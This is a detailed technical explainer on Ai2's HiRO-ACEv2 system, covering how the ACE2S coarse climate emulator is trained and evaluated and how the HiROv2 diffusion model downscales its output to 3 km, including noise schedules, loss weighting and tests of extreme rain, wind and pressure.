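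Under this score, a different forecast does better in the cell with an even chance of 100 mm or nothing. Two identical forecasts of 50 mm always score 50. If each forecast instead has an even chance of being 100 mm or nothing, both are right a quarter of the time (score 0), both are wrong a quarter of the time (score 100), and they disagree half the time (score 1.25). The average is about 26, so the network does better by predicting 100 mm or nothing at the right odds than by always predicting 50 mm.

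The factor 0.4875 is a compromise between two versions of the CRPS. The ordinary version uses 0.25 for two members, which gives too little credit for spread in such a small ensemble. The "fair" version corrects this by using 0.5, but if one member is exactly right, the other can take any value without worsening the score. If the true value is 10, members at 10 and 500 get a perfect score of 0. Lang and colleagues fixed this by mixing 95% of the fair version with 5% of the ordinary one, which gives that pair a score of about 6.

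CRPS scores each grid cell separately, so a forecast can have the right odds in every cell even if neighbouring cells are unrelated. When Perkins and colleagues trained with CRPS alone, the emulator produced too much small-scale variability. They added a second part, the spectral energy score, which converts both members and the truth into waves and applies the same kind of rule to the size and position of each wave. After scaling the two parts to similar size, they weighted CRPS at 0.9 and the spectral score at 0.1. With the weights reversed, specks of light rain appeared over deserts. The chosen mix leaves some excess small-scale variability in the stratosphere, which matters little for rain and wind at the surface.

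ACE2S almost eliminated the shortage of small-scale variability in rain. In ten-year runs, the errors in its long-term averages were 30% to 80% smaller than those of ACE2 trained on the same X-SHiELD data, though part of this improvement may come from other changes in training. However, Clark and colleagues found that ACE2S-SHiELD+ produces very light rain too often and moderate rain too rarely.

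### Three stages of training

Ai2 trained the emulator in three stages, starting with data from SHiELD, a 100 km model related to X-SHiELD. The data cover 30 years of historical conditions and 60 years of altered climates, which Clark and colleagues put together to separate the effects of ocean warming and carbon dioxide.

| Stage | Data | Updates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 90 years of SHiELD | 490,000 | Learning how global weather evolves |
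| New output | The same 90 years | 70,000 | Adding sea level pressure, which the downscaling model needs |
| Fine-tuning | 9 years of coarsened X-SHiELD | 73,000 | Matching X-SHiELD's weather |

Kwa and colleagues write in an appendix that the fine-tuning data covers ten years, but they state twice in the main text that training used nine. For this last stage, they also raised the weight of rain in the score from 0.5 to 5. Ai2 had chosen a low weight because ACE2 showed signs of overfitting on rain, with its forecasts for years outside the training data getting worse late in training.

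Nine years of data are not enough on their own, because consecutive six-hourly maps are very similar and slow variations such as El Niño go through only a few cycles in that time. When Perkins and colleagues trained the emulator on X-SHiELD data alone, the error in average rain increased by nearly 50%. The same nine years are enough for the downscaling model because it works on squares of 16 by 16 degrees, and each global map contains more than 150 of them.

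The first version's emulator was trained on 44 years of ERA5 before it was fine-tuned on X-SHiELD. Kwa and colleagues replaced ERA5 with SHiELD because SHiELD shares its base code with X-SHiELD and its tropical cyclones are distributed more like X-SHiELD's. In their comparison, the two emulators simulated average rain about equally well, but the one trained first on SHiELD produced cyclone statistics closer to X-SHiELD's.

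SHiELD is also a better fit than ERA5 for a network that must conserve water. ERA5 repeatedly nudges its simulated atmosphere towards observations, which adds or removes moisture without matching rain or evaporation. According to *ACE2*, ERA5's global water budget is off by up to about 0.5 mm a day at some steps. An emulator with a strict water budget can't reproduce such jumps.

### Learning from its own output

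A network that trains only on single steps always starts from a correct state. In a long run it starts from its own output, which contains small errors that it has never had to deal with. Perkins and colleagues therefore let the emulator run for a while before scoring it. For each batch of training examples, they drew the length of the run at random:

| Steps before scoring | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 20 |
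|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
| Share of batches | 60% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

Both members start from the same state and drift apart. Training scores only the last step and adjusts the weights based on that step alone, which saves a great deal of computing. Scoring all 20 steps worked equally well in early tests but took seven times as long per batch. Choosing lengths from 1 to 20 steps with equal probability led to large single-step errors in the stratosphere, and ACE2's method of always scoring two steps led to larger errors in long runs.

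HiRO-ACEv2 keeps this procedure, with the same mix of run lengths, two members, and a score for the last step only. Clark and colleagues used single steps for the first half of pretraining and this procedure for the second half. Kwa and colleagues used the same settings in both later stages. The first version used single steps throughout its ERA5 pretraining and longer runs only with X-SHiELD data.

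### How close the ten-year averages come

To test the finished emulator, Kwa and colleagues used it to simulate the years 2014 to 2023 five times. Each run started from a different state but used X-SHiELD's sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide. For each grid cell, they averaged each field over the ten years and subtracted X-SHiELD's average. The root-mean-square bias is the typical size of that difference across the globe.

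| Field | Five HiRO-ACEv2 runs: mean (range) | Single HiRO-ACEv1 run |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, in mm/day | 0.28 (0.27 to 0.30) | 0.23 |
| Pressure at sea level, in hPa | 0.59 (0.55 to 0.62) | No such output |
| Eastward wind at 10 m, in m/s | 0.20 (0.18 to 0.21) | 0.18 |
| Northward wind at 10 m, in m/s | 0.14 (0.13 to 0.15) | 0.13 |

Simulated average rainfall became slightly less accurate. All five new runs have a larger bias than the old run, so chance differences in the weather are unlikely to explain the change. For wind, the old values lie at the edge of the new range, so the difference could be due to chance.

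The rain bias is about 9% of the global average of 3 mm a day, and some of it is due to chance. For the first version, Perkins and colleagues estimated that over about a quarter of the globe, rain biases were larger than 0.1 mm a day and too large to be due to chance.

As in the tests of the first version, nine of the ten years compared were training years, but the network was scored during training only on forecasts of up to five days. *ACE2* shows that a network's long-term averages can get worse during training even while its short forecasts improve. One of the four networks that Perkins and colleagues trained for the first version also had much larger biases than the other three. The increase from 0.23 to 0.28 may therefore be partly due to chance in training.

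The rain errors have much the same pattern as in the first version, most visibly over the tropical west Pacific and South America. Kwa and colleagues conclude that most of the rain bias develops during fine-tuning on X-SHiELD, so better pretraining data is unlikely to remove it. Perkins and colleagues had suspected that small inconsistencies between ERA5 and X-SHiELD caused the errors, but they persisted after pretraining switched from ERA5 to SHiELD, even though the two datasets' rain differs from X-SHiELD's in quite different ways.

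## How the downscaling model adds 3 km detail

The downscaling model, HiROv2, is designed to arrange rain, wind and pressure within the coarse cells the way X-SHiELD would, not to correct large-scale errors. A region that is too dry in the coarse emulator's output therefore stays too dry at 3 km.

### Many storms fit one coarse map

Each coarse value is the average of 1,024 fine cells, so many different fine-scale patterns can match it. A network trained only to minimise squared error would predict a blurry average of those patterns. HiROv2 instead generates one of them at random, ideally as often as that kind of pattern occurs in X-SHiELD under the same coarse conditions.

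Perkins and colleagues gave HiROv1 the coarsened rain and wind of an X-SHiELD cyclone over the Philippines and generated 128 versions of the storm. The three they show all have spiral bands and a line of rain to the east, but differ in detail. None of the 128 versions perfectly reproduced the complete ring of heavy rain around the eye of X-SHiELD's cyclone, and one had two rain peaks at the centre, which is physically impossible.

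The spread of the 128 versions was about right. At each grid point, the researchers computed the range within two standard deviations of the average, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time. X-SHiELD's rainfall was outside that range at 5% of the points, which were scattered randomly across the map. This is good evidence that HiROv1 neither understated nor overstated the uncertainty, though only for one storm.

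### A smooth base and a correction

HiROv2 first normalises each coarse field by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts rain, wind and pressure on a common scale. It then interpolates them onto the fine grid with the bicubic method, a standard formula that computes each fine value from the 16 nearest coarse values. This produces a smooth surface of a million values with no visible cell edges, but it adds no information to the coarse fields.

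A diffusion model then generates a correction for each field in every fine cell, and HiROv2 adds it to the smooth interpolated value. If the interpolated eastward wind in a cell is 18 m/s and X-SHiELD's is 30 m/s, the right correction is +12 m/s.

The diffusion model generates the corrections from the four interpolated maps and the two fixed maps of surface height and land fraction. Surface height shows where air must rise and drop its rain. Land fraction helps mainly with wind, which land slows more than water does. The model doesn't receive temperature, humidity, the date or the latitude as inputs, so it has to infer from the coarse winds, for example, whether a cyclone is turning clockwise. Perkins and colleagues used few coarse inputs for simplicity and think adding more might improve accuracy a little.

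The idea of generating only a correction comes from CorrDiff, which Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*. The team, mainly at NVIDIA, wanted to turn 25 km weather data for the area around Taiwan into 2 km data. They first trained a diffusion model to generate the 2 km fields directly, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent maps, so they split the task in two. An ordinary neural network, trained on squared error, predicts the average of all the fine maps that fit the coarse one. A diffusion model then generates the difference between that average and a particular fine map.

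The split helps because the difference varies less than the full field. Take a place where the wind averages 5 m/s on calm days and 25 m/s on stormy days, with equally many of each, and varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. The variance of the wind is the variance within each type of day plus the variance between the two averages:

3² + 10² = 109

If the first network can identify the type of day from the coarse map, it can subtract the right average. The second term then disappears, and the diffusion model only has to handle a variance of 9. *Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution of Adriatic Sea Oceanographic Fields* (2026) follows the same reasoning and applies CorrDiff, with its design unchanged, to maps of the sea.

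HiRO replaces CorrDiff's first network with interpolation, which is faster and leaves only the diffusion model to train. But interpolation doesn't give the average of the possible fine maps. Rain is almost always heavier on the windward side of a mountain range than an interpolated map shows, and CorrDiff's first network would learn this. In HiRO, the diffusion model has to learn such regular effects of terrain along with the random detail.

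The extra work could be considerable. When Mardani and colleagues tested CorrDiff on Typhoon Haikui, which struck Taiwan in 2023, the first network alone removed about half the error in the storm's large-scale wind. Perkins and colleagues still found a crude base much better than none. When they trained a model to generate the full fields directly, they could not match the skill of the version that generates corrections. They suspect the large jump in resolution was the cause, since HiRO refines the grid 32-fold and CorrDiff only 12.5-fold.

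HiROv2 learns to make the 1,024 fine values in each coarse cell average to the coarse value only because they do in its training examples. The training loss doesn't enforce this match. The coarse emulator, by contrast, has a corrector that balances its water budget exactly.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model learns to generate maps by learning to clean up noisy ones. HiROv2 follows the version of the method that Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) at NVIDIA set out in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, known as EDM. Each training example takes five steps:

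1. Take a fine X-SHiELD map and subtract the interpolated coarse map. The result is the true correction, y.
2. Draw a noise level, σ.
3. Add an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every value in y. These random numbers are the noise, n.
4. Give the noisy correction, the noise level and the six maps described above, x, to a neural network called the denoiser, D, which estimates the clean correction.
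5. Compare the estimate with y and adjust the network to reduce the error.

The loss that training minimises is a weighted squared error, averaged over all grid points, fields and examples:

loss = average of λ(σ) × w × (D(y + n; σ, x) − y)²

The weight λ(σ) sets how much each noise level counts, and the weight w sets how much each field counts. These weights and the choice of noise levels strongly affect how well the model handles extremes.

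The denoiser is trained with squared error, which blurred the deterministic emulator's maps. The best possible denoiser also returns an average, but only over the clean maps that are compatible with the noisy one. When the noise is strong, almost any storm is compatible, so the estimate is blurred. As the noise weakens, the noisy map shows where the storm is, and the estimate becomes sharper.

For example, suppose the true correction at some point is either +1 or −1 with equal odds, a simplified case that Karras and colleagues also use. The best estimate from a noisy value v is then tanh(v/σ²), where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to +1.

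| Noise level σ | Noisy value v | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.997 |

At σ = 10, a value of 8 is almost as likely to have come from −1 as from 1, so the estimate stays near their average, zero. A value of 0.8 at σ = 0.5 almost certainly came from 1.

In a full map, large features emerge from the noise before small ones. Noise with σ = 10 hides a correction of 1 in any single cell. But averaging over a block of 32 × 32 cells reduces the noise to about 0.3, so the denoiser can detect that the whole block is too wet or too dry.

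The denoiser is a U-Net, a type of network that processes a map at several resolutions. It starts with the full 512 × 512 grid, halves the resolution five times until the grid is 16 × 16, and then works back up, reusing what it computed at each resolution on the way down. At the lowest resolution, each cell matches one coarse cell, so the network can relate distant parts of a storm, while at full resolution it processes details as small as a single cloudburst.

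The noisy values can be thousands of times larger at one noise level than at another, which would make training difficult. The EDM method therefore rescales the noisy map before it enters the network and blends the network's output, F, with the noisy map. With the data's standard deviation set to 1, as in HiROv2, the estimate is

D = (noisy map) / (σ² + 1) + F × σ / √(σ² + 1)

At σ = 2000, the first term is negligible, so the network has to estimate the clean correction directly. At σ = 0.005, the estimate is the noisy map plus 0.005 times the network's output, so the network only has to identify the small remaining noise, and its mistakes have little effect.

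### From noise to weather in 18 steps

To generate a new map, HiROv2 starts with pure noise at σ = 2000 and reduces it in 18 steps. The starting noise is this high because it must be strong enough to hide even the heaviest rain rates, which lie far more than ten standard deviations above the mean. One denoiser handles noise levels above 200 and another handles those below.

In each step, the denoiser estimates the clean correction and the program moves the noisy map part of the way towards it:

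new map = estimate + (next σ / current σ) × (current map − estimate)

If the noise level falls from 2000 to 1402, the map moves 30% of the way to the estimate. It doesn't move all the way because the early estimates are blurred. The program then runs the denoiser again at the new position and redoes the step using the average of the two directions, a technique called Heun's method. The last step skips this second run, so generating one square takes 35 runs of the denoiser.

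Karras and colleagues space the noise levels with the following formula, in which Kwa and colleagues use 2000 for σ_max, 0.005 for σ_min and 7 for ρ:

σᵢ = [σ_max^(1/ρ) + (i/17) × (σ_min^(1/ρ) − σ_max^(1/ρ))]^ρ, for i = 0 to 17

The formula takes the seventh root of both ends of the noise range, divides the interval between the roots into 17 equal steps, and raises the value at each step to the seventh power. The seventh root of 2000 is 2.962 and that of 0.005 is 0.469. For i = 9, the value is 2.962 − (9/17) × 2.493 = 1.642, so the noise level is 1.642⁷, or about 32. After the last level, the noise drops to zero.

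| Level i | Noise level σ | Distance from the estimate kept in the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 70% |
| 5 | 273 | 62% |
| 9 | 32 | 52% |
| 13 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 16 | 0.034 | 15% |
| 17 | 0.005 | 0% |

The parameter ρ determines how many of the steps are at low noise levels, where fine detail forms. Karras and colleagues calculated that ρ = 3 would spread the numerical error almost evenly over the steps, but values from 5 to 10 produced better images, so they chose 7. *Score-Optimal Diffusion Schedules* (2024) computes the spacing by optimisation instead of trial and error, and the resulting schedule has a similar shape.

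Both results come from photographs, for which the noise starts at 80. HiROv2's noise starts at 2000, so it has fewer steps for fine detail. Only 4 of its 18 noise levels are below the standard deviation of the data, compared with 6 of 18 in the original settings.

In the example with two possible corrections, a positive starting value ends at +1 and a negative one at −1. Each happens half the time, which matches the correct odds, and no value ends at zero, the meaningless average of the two. HiROv2 generates a million values together in the same way. Because the denoiser processes the whole square at once, it can keep the wind consistent with the pressure and the rain consistent with both.

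The EDM method can also add a little fresh noise at each step, which can correct earlier errors but can also wash out detail. In tests by Karras and colleagues, this improved results on a large, varied collection of images and made them worse on a smaller one. HiROv2 doesn't add fresh noise, so the coarse map and the starting noise together determine the output. Running the same coarse map with different starting noise gives another version of the storm.

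### Squares, seams and the polar limits

HiROv2 generates one 16-by-16-degree square at a time because a global 3 km map is too large for a graphics processor to handle at once. Small squares also reduce the computation for users who need only one region.

Kwa and colleagues cut each training map into such squares, but they shift the cutting grid by a random distance of up to 16 degrees in each direction for every batch of examples. The same mountain range can therefore appear in the middle of a square, at its edge or split between two. When Perkins and colleagues trained HiROv1 with a fixed grid, it did about as well on the squares it was trained on but worse on squares in other positions. They also tried 8-by-8-degree squares, which slightly increased errors in average rain over mountains.

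For a larger region, HiROv2 generates several squares that overlap by one degree. Two squares side by side cover 31 degrees, and a 17-by-17-degree region needs four squares. Kwa and colleagues fixed the size of the squares because the network can make larger errors on other sizes.

The model generates each square from its own noise, so neighbouring squares can have different storms in the strip where they overlap. To avoid a visible break between squares, the software averages the two versions across this strip, which is 32 fine cells wide. If one square has 1,000 mm of rain a day at some point and the other is dry there, the finished map shows 500 mm a day. Local peaks in these strips therefore tend to be too weak. The strips cover about 13% of a large map.

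Ai2 lists these blending errors among HiROv2's known weaknesses. Anyone studying a single hurricane can avoid them by centring one square on the storm. For large regions, Kwa and colleagues suggest combining neighbouring squares after every denoising step instead of once at the end, so that the storms match across squares as they form.

Ai2 trained and tested HiROv2 only between 66°S and 70°N, which leaves out nearly all of Antarctica, northern Greenland and most of the Arctic Ocean. For HiROv1, at least, there were also fewer training examples near these limits, because Perkins and colleagues discarded incomplete squares at the edges. According to Ai2's software documentation, *Downscaling Inference*, users can request latitudes up to 88° in either hemisphere, but the output beyond the training range is untested. One reason for caution is that a fine cell at 88° is still about 3.5 km from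 north to south but only about 120 m from east to west, much narrower than any in the training data.

### Average rain over mountains

Over a year, random differences between storms largely cancel out, and the regular effects of terrain remain. Average rain in mountains is therefore a good test of whether the diffusion model has learned these effects, which CorrDiff leaves to a separate network. The published figures are for HiROv1. Perkins and colleagues gave it coarsened X-SHiELD data for the western United States in 2023, the held-out year, and compared the average rain in its output with that in the original 3 km data.

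| Method | Root-mean-square bias in average rain, western US, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Bicubic interpolation alone | 0.8 mm/day |
| Interpolation plus HiROv1's correction | 0.2 mm/day |

The correction reduced the typical error by three quarters, and the region as a whole was neither too wet nor too dry. The error was below 1 mm a day almost everywhere. In places with at least 0.5 mm of rain a day, it averaged about 7.5% of local rainfall. Some of this error is due to chance.

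In its remaining errors, HiROv1 tended to put too little rain on wet mountain tops and too much on the drier lee side, which is sheltered from the wind. This matters for water supply because rain that falls beyond the crest flows into a different river basin. The test used the same mountains as the training data, so it shows that HiROv1 works for a new year of weather over familiar terrain, which is what most users need, but not that it can predict from surface height alone how any mountain range affects rain.

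Between 65°S and 65°N, HiROv1's root-mean-square bias for 2023 was 0.3 mm a day. Faint outlines of the coarse 100 km grid cells remained in the errors over the equatorial eastern Pacific and Atlantic after the correction.

When the coarse emulator supplied the input, the bias for that year rose to 0.9 mm a day. Much of the increase came from differences between the emulator's weather and X-SHiELD's. At 80% of grid points, the difference from X-SHiELD was no larger than chance could explain. A ten-year run over the western United States gives a more reliable estimate because more of the chance variation averages out. In that run, the bias was 0.4 mm a day, with errors of 1 to 2 mm a day in parts of California's mountains. Perkins and colleagues attribute most of this bias to the coarse emulator, which produced too little rain over the southwestern states.

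For HiROv2, the model card lists low biases in long-term averages and realistic rain patterns over mountains as strengths, but gives no figures.

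## How HiROv2 was trained to reproduce extremes

HiROv1's heaviest rain was too weak. The 99.9999th percentile of its rain rates (the value that one data point in a million exceeds) was 78% of X-SHiELD's in the perfect-prediction test and 73% with input from the coarse emulator. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the downscaling model, and Ai2 made five changes to that model's training.

### Why HiROv1's heaviest rain was too weak

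Perkins and colleagues thought the rarity of extreme cloudbursts was a likely factor, since very few of the coarse maps with moderate tropical rain conceal one. Kwa and colleagues later traced much of the problem instead to training noise that was usually too weak to hide the heaviest rain.

The heaviest bursts lie so many standard deviations above the mean because most places are dry most of the time, which keeps the standard deviation small. Suppose a cloudburst covers 5 × 5 fine cells and the true correction in each is +30 standard deviations. At a noise level of σ = 10, averaging over the 25 cells reduces the noise to 2, so the storm stands out. The denoiser can then copy the storm from the noisy map without learning which coarse maps go with such storms. The noise hides this storm only above about σ = 150, where the noise in the 25-cell average reaches 30, the same as the correction.

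When the finished model generates a new map, it starts from pure noise and has to create any storm from the coarse map alone, which it rarely had to do in training. *Climate in a Bottle* (Brenowitz, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in cBottle, an NVIDIA system that generates global weather maps with diffusion models. With too little noise in training, cBottle never learned to create large signals such as the seasonal cycle on its own. This fault is called signal-leak bias because part of the answer leaks through the noise during training.

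HiROv1 was trained with noise levels, σ, drawn from a log-normal distribution. The logarithm of σ followed a bell curve with a mean of −1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.8, so the median noise level was 0.3. Generation started at a noise level of 200, but only about one training example in 3,600 had noise above 150. Few of those examples would have contained an extreme storm, so the denoiser had very little training on extreme storms at high noise levels, which it needed in order to generate them.

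The log-normal distribution came from Karras and colleagues, who designed it for photographs. They found that training made little difference at very high noise levels, where the best estimate approaches the average of all the images, so they concentrated on the middle levels. Pixels also have a maximum brightness, so photographs contain no values dozens of standard deviations from the mean. Perkins and colleagues knew that storms needed more noise, and widened the bell curve from its original standard deviation of 1.2. This raised the share of examples above σ = 10 from 0.2% to 2.6%, which was still too little.

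### More training at high noise levels

The first change was to draw noise levels from a log-uniform distribution, which gives every tenfold range of σ the same share of the examples. For the denoiser that works between 0.005 and 200, the share above 10 is

ln(200/10) / ln(200/0.005) = 3.00 / 10.60 = 28%

In HiROv1's distribution, σ = 10 was (ln 10 + 1.2)/1.8 = 1.95 standard deviations above the mean of the bell curve, so 2.6% of the distribution was above σ = 10.

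| Noise level σ | HiROv1, log-normal | HiROv2, log-uniform from 0.005 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 16% | 22% |
| 0.05 to 10 | 81% | 50% |
| Above 10 | 2.6% | 28% |

The extra high-noise examples replace some from the middle range, whose share falls from about four fifths to half. Kwa and colleagues found that the new distribution improved the simulation of extreme rain but had no significant effect on extreme wind or pressure. This fits their explanation, because wind and pressure values don't get as far from the mean as the heaviest rain does.

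Ai2 also raised the starting noise level for generation from 200 to 2000. To choose this level, they plotted the training loss for rain against the noise level. The loss rises as the noise hides more of the storm, then levels off once even the largest values are hidden. They set the starting level safely beyond that point.

Brenowitz and colleagues instead calculate the highest noise level, which grows with the square root of the number of values in a map. It grows because a pattern that covers many cells remains detectable under noise that would hide it in any one of them. A HiROv2 square has 512 × 512 cells, so by this reasoning, a correction of one standard deviation across the whole square remains detectable until the noise level σ approaches 512. This helps explain why HiROv2 needs a noise level far above any single value in its data.

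*Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (2026) independently supports the diagnosis, using a system that adds detail to forecasts for several weeks ahead. Even under very strong noise, that system's denoiser had a smaller error on real weather maps than on pure noise of the same variance, so some structure was still visible. The researchers chose a different remedy, keeping the log-normal distribution for a million training steps, which preserved the emphasis on fine detail, and then adding 100,000 steps with stronger noise. Their work supports training with more noise but not the log-uniform distribution in particular.

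*Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (2026) also uses log-uniform noise for rain. It adopts the method from Brenowitz and colleagues, so it is more a sign that the idea is spreading than an independent test of it.

### A second denoiser for the noisiest steps

When Kwa and colleagues trained a single denoiser for all four fields and the full range of noise, it could not produce the strongest winds. Rain needs noise levels up to 2000, but they judged that 200 would have been enough for wind and pressure alone. If noise levels are drawn log-uniformly from 0.005 to 2000, 18% of the training examples have noise above 200. In those examples the noise completely hides wind and pressure, so the denoiser learns nothing about their fine detail.

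The second change was therefore to train two separate networks, one for noise levels above σ = 200 and one for levels below it. The formula for the noise levels in generation gives 2000, 1402, 964, 649, 427 and 273 for the first six steps and 170 for the seventh, so 6 of the 18 steps start with the high-noise network. The second run in each step uses the next noise level, so the sixth step uses both networks, and the high-noise network does 11 of the 35 runs.

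The high-noise denoiser sets the broad outline of the rain. The low-noise denoiser adds the finer detail and determines almost everything about wind and pressure. The high-noise network has 46 million parameters and the low-noise network has 32 million, about as many as HiROv1's only denoiser. Only one network runs at a time, so the second denoiser uses more memory but doesn't increase the number of runs.

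Kwa and colleagues call the split blunt but effective. They took the idea from cBottle, where Brenowitz and colleagues used it instead to limit overfitting at high noise levels. A few decades of weather contain only a few El Niños, and a large network can memorise them. Brenowitz and colleagues used three denoisers, and for the higher noise levels they chose versions from earlier in training, before overfitting began. Two Ai2 scientists, Oliver Watt-Meyer and Christopher Bretherton, had alerted them to overfitting in the version of cBottle already released. Downscaling is less prone to overfitting, partly because each global map supplies many separate local examples.

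Longer training probably doesn't explain why HiROv2 reproduces extremes better than HiROv1. HiROv2's low-noise denoiser was trained for 105,600 updates and its high-noise denoiser for 52,800, compared with about 740,000 for HiROv1, though HiROv2's batches were twice as large.

### Less weight on rain and on the faintest noise

The third and fourth changes alter the training loss of the low-noise denoiser only. The loss is a squared error, so errors on large values add much more to it. In a strong storm, rain can be ten times as many standard deviations from the mean as the most extreme wind or pressure. Suppose the rain correction at some point is 50, the wind correction is 5, and the denoiser gets both wrong by 10%. The squared errors are then 25 for rain and 0.25 for wind. Training would reduce the rain error first, even if that increased the wind error.

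Kwa and colleagues multiplied the rain error by 0.2. In the example, this lowers rain's contribution from 100 times that of wind to 20 times. Rain still dominates in the most violent storms. In the high-noise denoiser, rain keeps its full weight, which makes sense because rain is the reason for having the high-noise range.

The fourth change concerns λ(σ), the factor that determines how much each noise level counts. With the data's standard deviation set to 1, it is

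λ(σ) = ((σ² + 1) / σ²)^a

The standard EDM method uses a = 1. Kwa and colleagues lowered it to 0.75.

| Noise level σ | Weight with a = 1 | Weight with a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 401 | 90 |
| 0.005 | 40,001 | 2,828 |

The weights are so large at low noise because EDM scales down the network's output there, by a factor of about 20 at σ = 0.05. With a = 1, the weight exactly cancels this scaling, so an error of a given size in the network's output counts equally at every noise level.

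That is unfair because noise levels are not equally hard. At the lowest levels, the network has to distinguish very faint noise from real fine texture, which Karras and colleagues describe as difficult and irrelevant. Kwa and colleagues found that the weighted loss below σ = 0.05 was about ten times as large as the loss above σ = 1. Training therefore concentrated on the smallest features, which hindered learning of larger ones and of extreme values. Log-uniform sampling worsens this imbalance by raising the share of examples below 0.05 from 16% to 22%. Only the last 2 of the 18 generation steps start at such low noise.

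With a = 0.75, the weight at σ = 0.05 falls from about 401 to about 90, a factor of 4.5, while the weight at σ = 10 hardly changes. This reduces the tenfold imbalance to roughly twofold. The high-noise denoiser keeps a = 1, but this makes no practical difference because the weight above σ = 200 is almost exactly 1 for any exponent.

### More training squares from the tropics

The fifth change addresses rarity, the cause Perkins and colleagues had suspected. HiROv1 learned equally from all parts of its training region. For HiROv2, Kwa and colleagues made a square eight times as likely to be chosen if its centre lay within 30° of the equator, where most tropical cyclones occur. About half of all possible squares meet this condition, so the weighting raises their share of training examples to almost 90%.

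According to Kwa and colleagues, this improved HiROv2's simulation of the most extreme rain and wind in tropical cyclones without significantly harming long-term averages or storms outside the tropics. They give no separate figures for either claim. Some harm is plausible, because only about a tenth of the example squares are now outside the tropics. HiROv2 doesn't take latitude as an input, so if a summer thunderstorm over the US Midwest looks the same at 100 km as one over central Africa, HiROv2 will tend to give it the African storm's fine structure. A global test of extreme rain would barely detect these errors, since much of that rain falls in the tropics.

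### Which changes helped which fields

Kwa and colleagues compared three versions of the downscaling model on coarsened X-SHiELD data for 2023, the held-out year.

| | HiROv1 | Single-denoiser HiROv2 | Final HiROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Log-normal | Log-uniform | Log-uniform |
| Denoisers | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reduced weight on rain and faint noise | No | No | Yes |
| Extra tropical squares | No | Yes | Yes |
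| Output | Rain | Rain, wind, pressure | Rain, wind, pressure |

Most of the improvement in extreme rain appears between HiROv1 and the single-denoiser version. Switching from one denoiser to two, with the new weights, mainly improves the simulated pressure extremes and strongest winds. It also brings the one-in-a-million rain rate slightly closer to X-SHiELD's.

Kwa and colleagues say that their comparison is not a true ablation, in which researchers remove one component at a time to measure its effect. Besides using different noise from HiROv1, the single-denoiser version trained on extra tropical squares and produces more fields. They say these other differences don't substantially affect the global distribution of rain, but they don't show the data. If they're right, the new noise distribution is the main reason the rain is stronger, and weak training noise was a bigger problem than the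 rarity of extremes.

The final version adds a second denoiser, lowers the weight on rain and changes the exponent all in one step, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The new weight and exponent alone might have produced most of the gain in wind, or the extra parameters of a second network might have done so without them. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to use HiROv2, but a team building a similar system can't tell from the comparison whether it needs two networks.

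### How close the extremes come

In the perfect-prediction test for 2023, the final HiROv2 is within 3% of X-SHiELD at the 99.9999th percentile for every output field. HiROv1 underestimated rain by 22% at that percentile.

A small error in a percentile can mean a larger error in how often extreme rain occurs. Suppose X-SHiELD's rain exceeds 500 mm a day at one data point in 10,000 and 1,500 mm a day at one in a million (the second figure is assumed for illustration). If the frequency falls by the same factor for each extra millimetre, a model that is 3% too low at the one-in-a-million level produces rain above 1,500 mm a day about 20% less often than X-SHiELD. A model that is 22% too low, as HiROv1 was, produces it about a tenth as often.

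For pressure, "within 3%" is a weak claim. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa, and the centre of a very strong hurricane might be at 925 hPa. Three percent of 925 hPa is about 28 hPa, almost a third of the difference between those two pressures. A model could therefore meet the 3% standard and still get the depth of its strongest storms badly wrong. The full distribution of pressure values is better evidence, and it follows X-SHiELD's closely in the perfect-prediction test.

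To test the complete system, Kwa and colleagues took the last year of a ten-year free-running simulation by the coarse emulator and downscaled it between 65°S and 65°N. The distributions of all four fields again match X-SHiELD's out to about the 99.9999th percentile, although they give no percentage for this test. The coarse emulator's weather is therefore realistic enough for the downscaling model. The complete system has slight low biases for wind speeds of about 35 to 80 m/s and for pressures below about 925 hPa, so it seems to produce hurricane-force winds and very deep storms a little too rarely.

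Chance matters more in this test because the free-running simulation has its own storms. The strongest winds almost certainly come mainly from tropical cyclones, and Kwa and colleagues found only 72 in X-SHiELD's simulation of 2023. A few more or fewer very strong cyclones would noticeably change the far end of the distribution. One simulated year isn't enough to tell whether the slight low biases are systematic.

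### What "one in a million" means

Ai2 counts once-in-a-million events among the roughly 70 billion values per field pooled over the whole test region and year. The 70,000 or so values above the one-in-a-million threshold come from far fewer storms. For example, if a hurricane's strongest winds form a ring 10 km wide at a distance of 30 km from the centre, the ring covers about 1,900 square km, or around 170 cells in the tropics. A single map of the storm could therefore supply 170 of the most extreme values. Over three days, the storm could supply about 2,000.

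The one-in-a-million mark also differs from a return period, which is the average time between events at one place. If the climate were the same everywhere, a single cell, with 1,460 six-hourly values a year, would exceed the mark about once in 685 years. But many of the highest rain rates occur over tropical oceans, where a cell may exceed the mark much more often, while a cell in the Sahara may never exceed it. A planner who wants the 100-year rainfall for a town therefore needs the distribution for that town.

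Pooling can also hide errors that cancel out. If HiROv2 made extreme rain too strong over the Indian Ocean and too weak over Central America, the global distribution could still match X-SHiELD's. Pooling can hide errors within storms too. HiROv2 tends to underestimate the peak wind in X-SHiELD's strongest cyclones, even though its pooled winds match to within 3%. The 3% figure is good evidence that HiROv2 produces about the right number of extreme values worldwide, but much weaker evidence that they occur in the right places.

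### How independent the test year is

No network trained on data from 2023, the test year. But training produces many saved versions of a network, called checkpoints, and researchers have to choose one to release. If they choose the checkpoint that does best on 2023, its score for that year will be slightly too good, because part of its success is luck.

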